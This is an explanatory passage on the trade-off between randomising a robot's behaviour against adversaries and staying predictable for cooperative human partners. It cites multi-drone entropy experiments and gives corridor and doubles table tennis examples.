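Randomising can help a robot against opponents, but it hurts when the robot is among people who share its goal. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor and get past each other only if the person correctly anticipates which side the robot will take. If the robot goes left with probability $p$, the person does best to expect the more likely side, and the two still get in each other's way with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. This probability is zero if the person knows that the robot always goes left, but one half if the robot tosses a coin, however much experience the person has.

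Paruchuri and colleagues measured how much reward simulated teams lose by randomising. Two drones had to destroy a landmine on the left or right of a convoy's route, without communicating, while an unknown adversary watched them. They succeeded only if both fired at the correct side at the same time, and firing at opposite sides brought a heavy penalty. Over three time steps, the team could reach an entropy of 3.62 if it had to keep half of the best reward, but only 1.06 if it had to keep 90 percent. Even at half the reward, it fell short of the maximum entropy, which the single drones had reached with about the same loss.

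The penalty for getting in each other's way was part of the reason. In one version of the task, with the floor at 70 percent of the best reward, cutting the penalty to a twelfth raised the achievable entropy from 1.87 to 2.53. These teams planned together in advance and included no people, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a robot's randomness would hinder a human partner. The mechanism should still apply, because a person who can't tell what the robot will do also has to choose an action that may clash with it.

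Regular behaviour helps only partners who know and follow the rule behind it, as Lauffer and colleagues showed with their clockwise cook. Strangers also need to be able to read a robot's intentions from its movements, so it is risky for a robot to move in the same style when helping people as when competing against them.

A robot can still randomise some of its choices while keeping others predictable. Paruchuri and colleagues' second method lets the designer drop the randomness requirement in any state that an adversary cannot attack. In doubles table tennis, partners must hit alternately, so each has to move out of the other's way after every stroke. A robot could choose a random target for each ball and then always step aside in the same direction, because by then the opponents can see where the ball is going and only its partner still needs to know where the robot will be.
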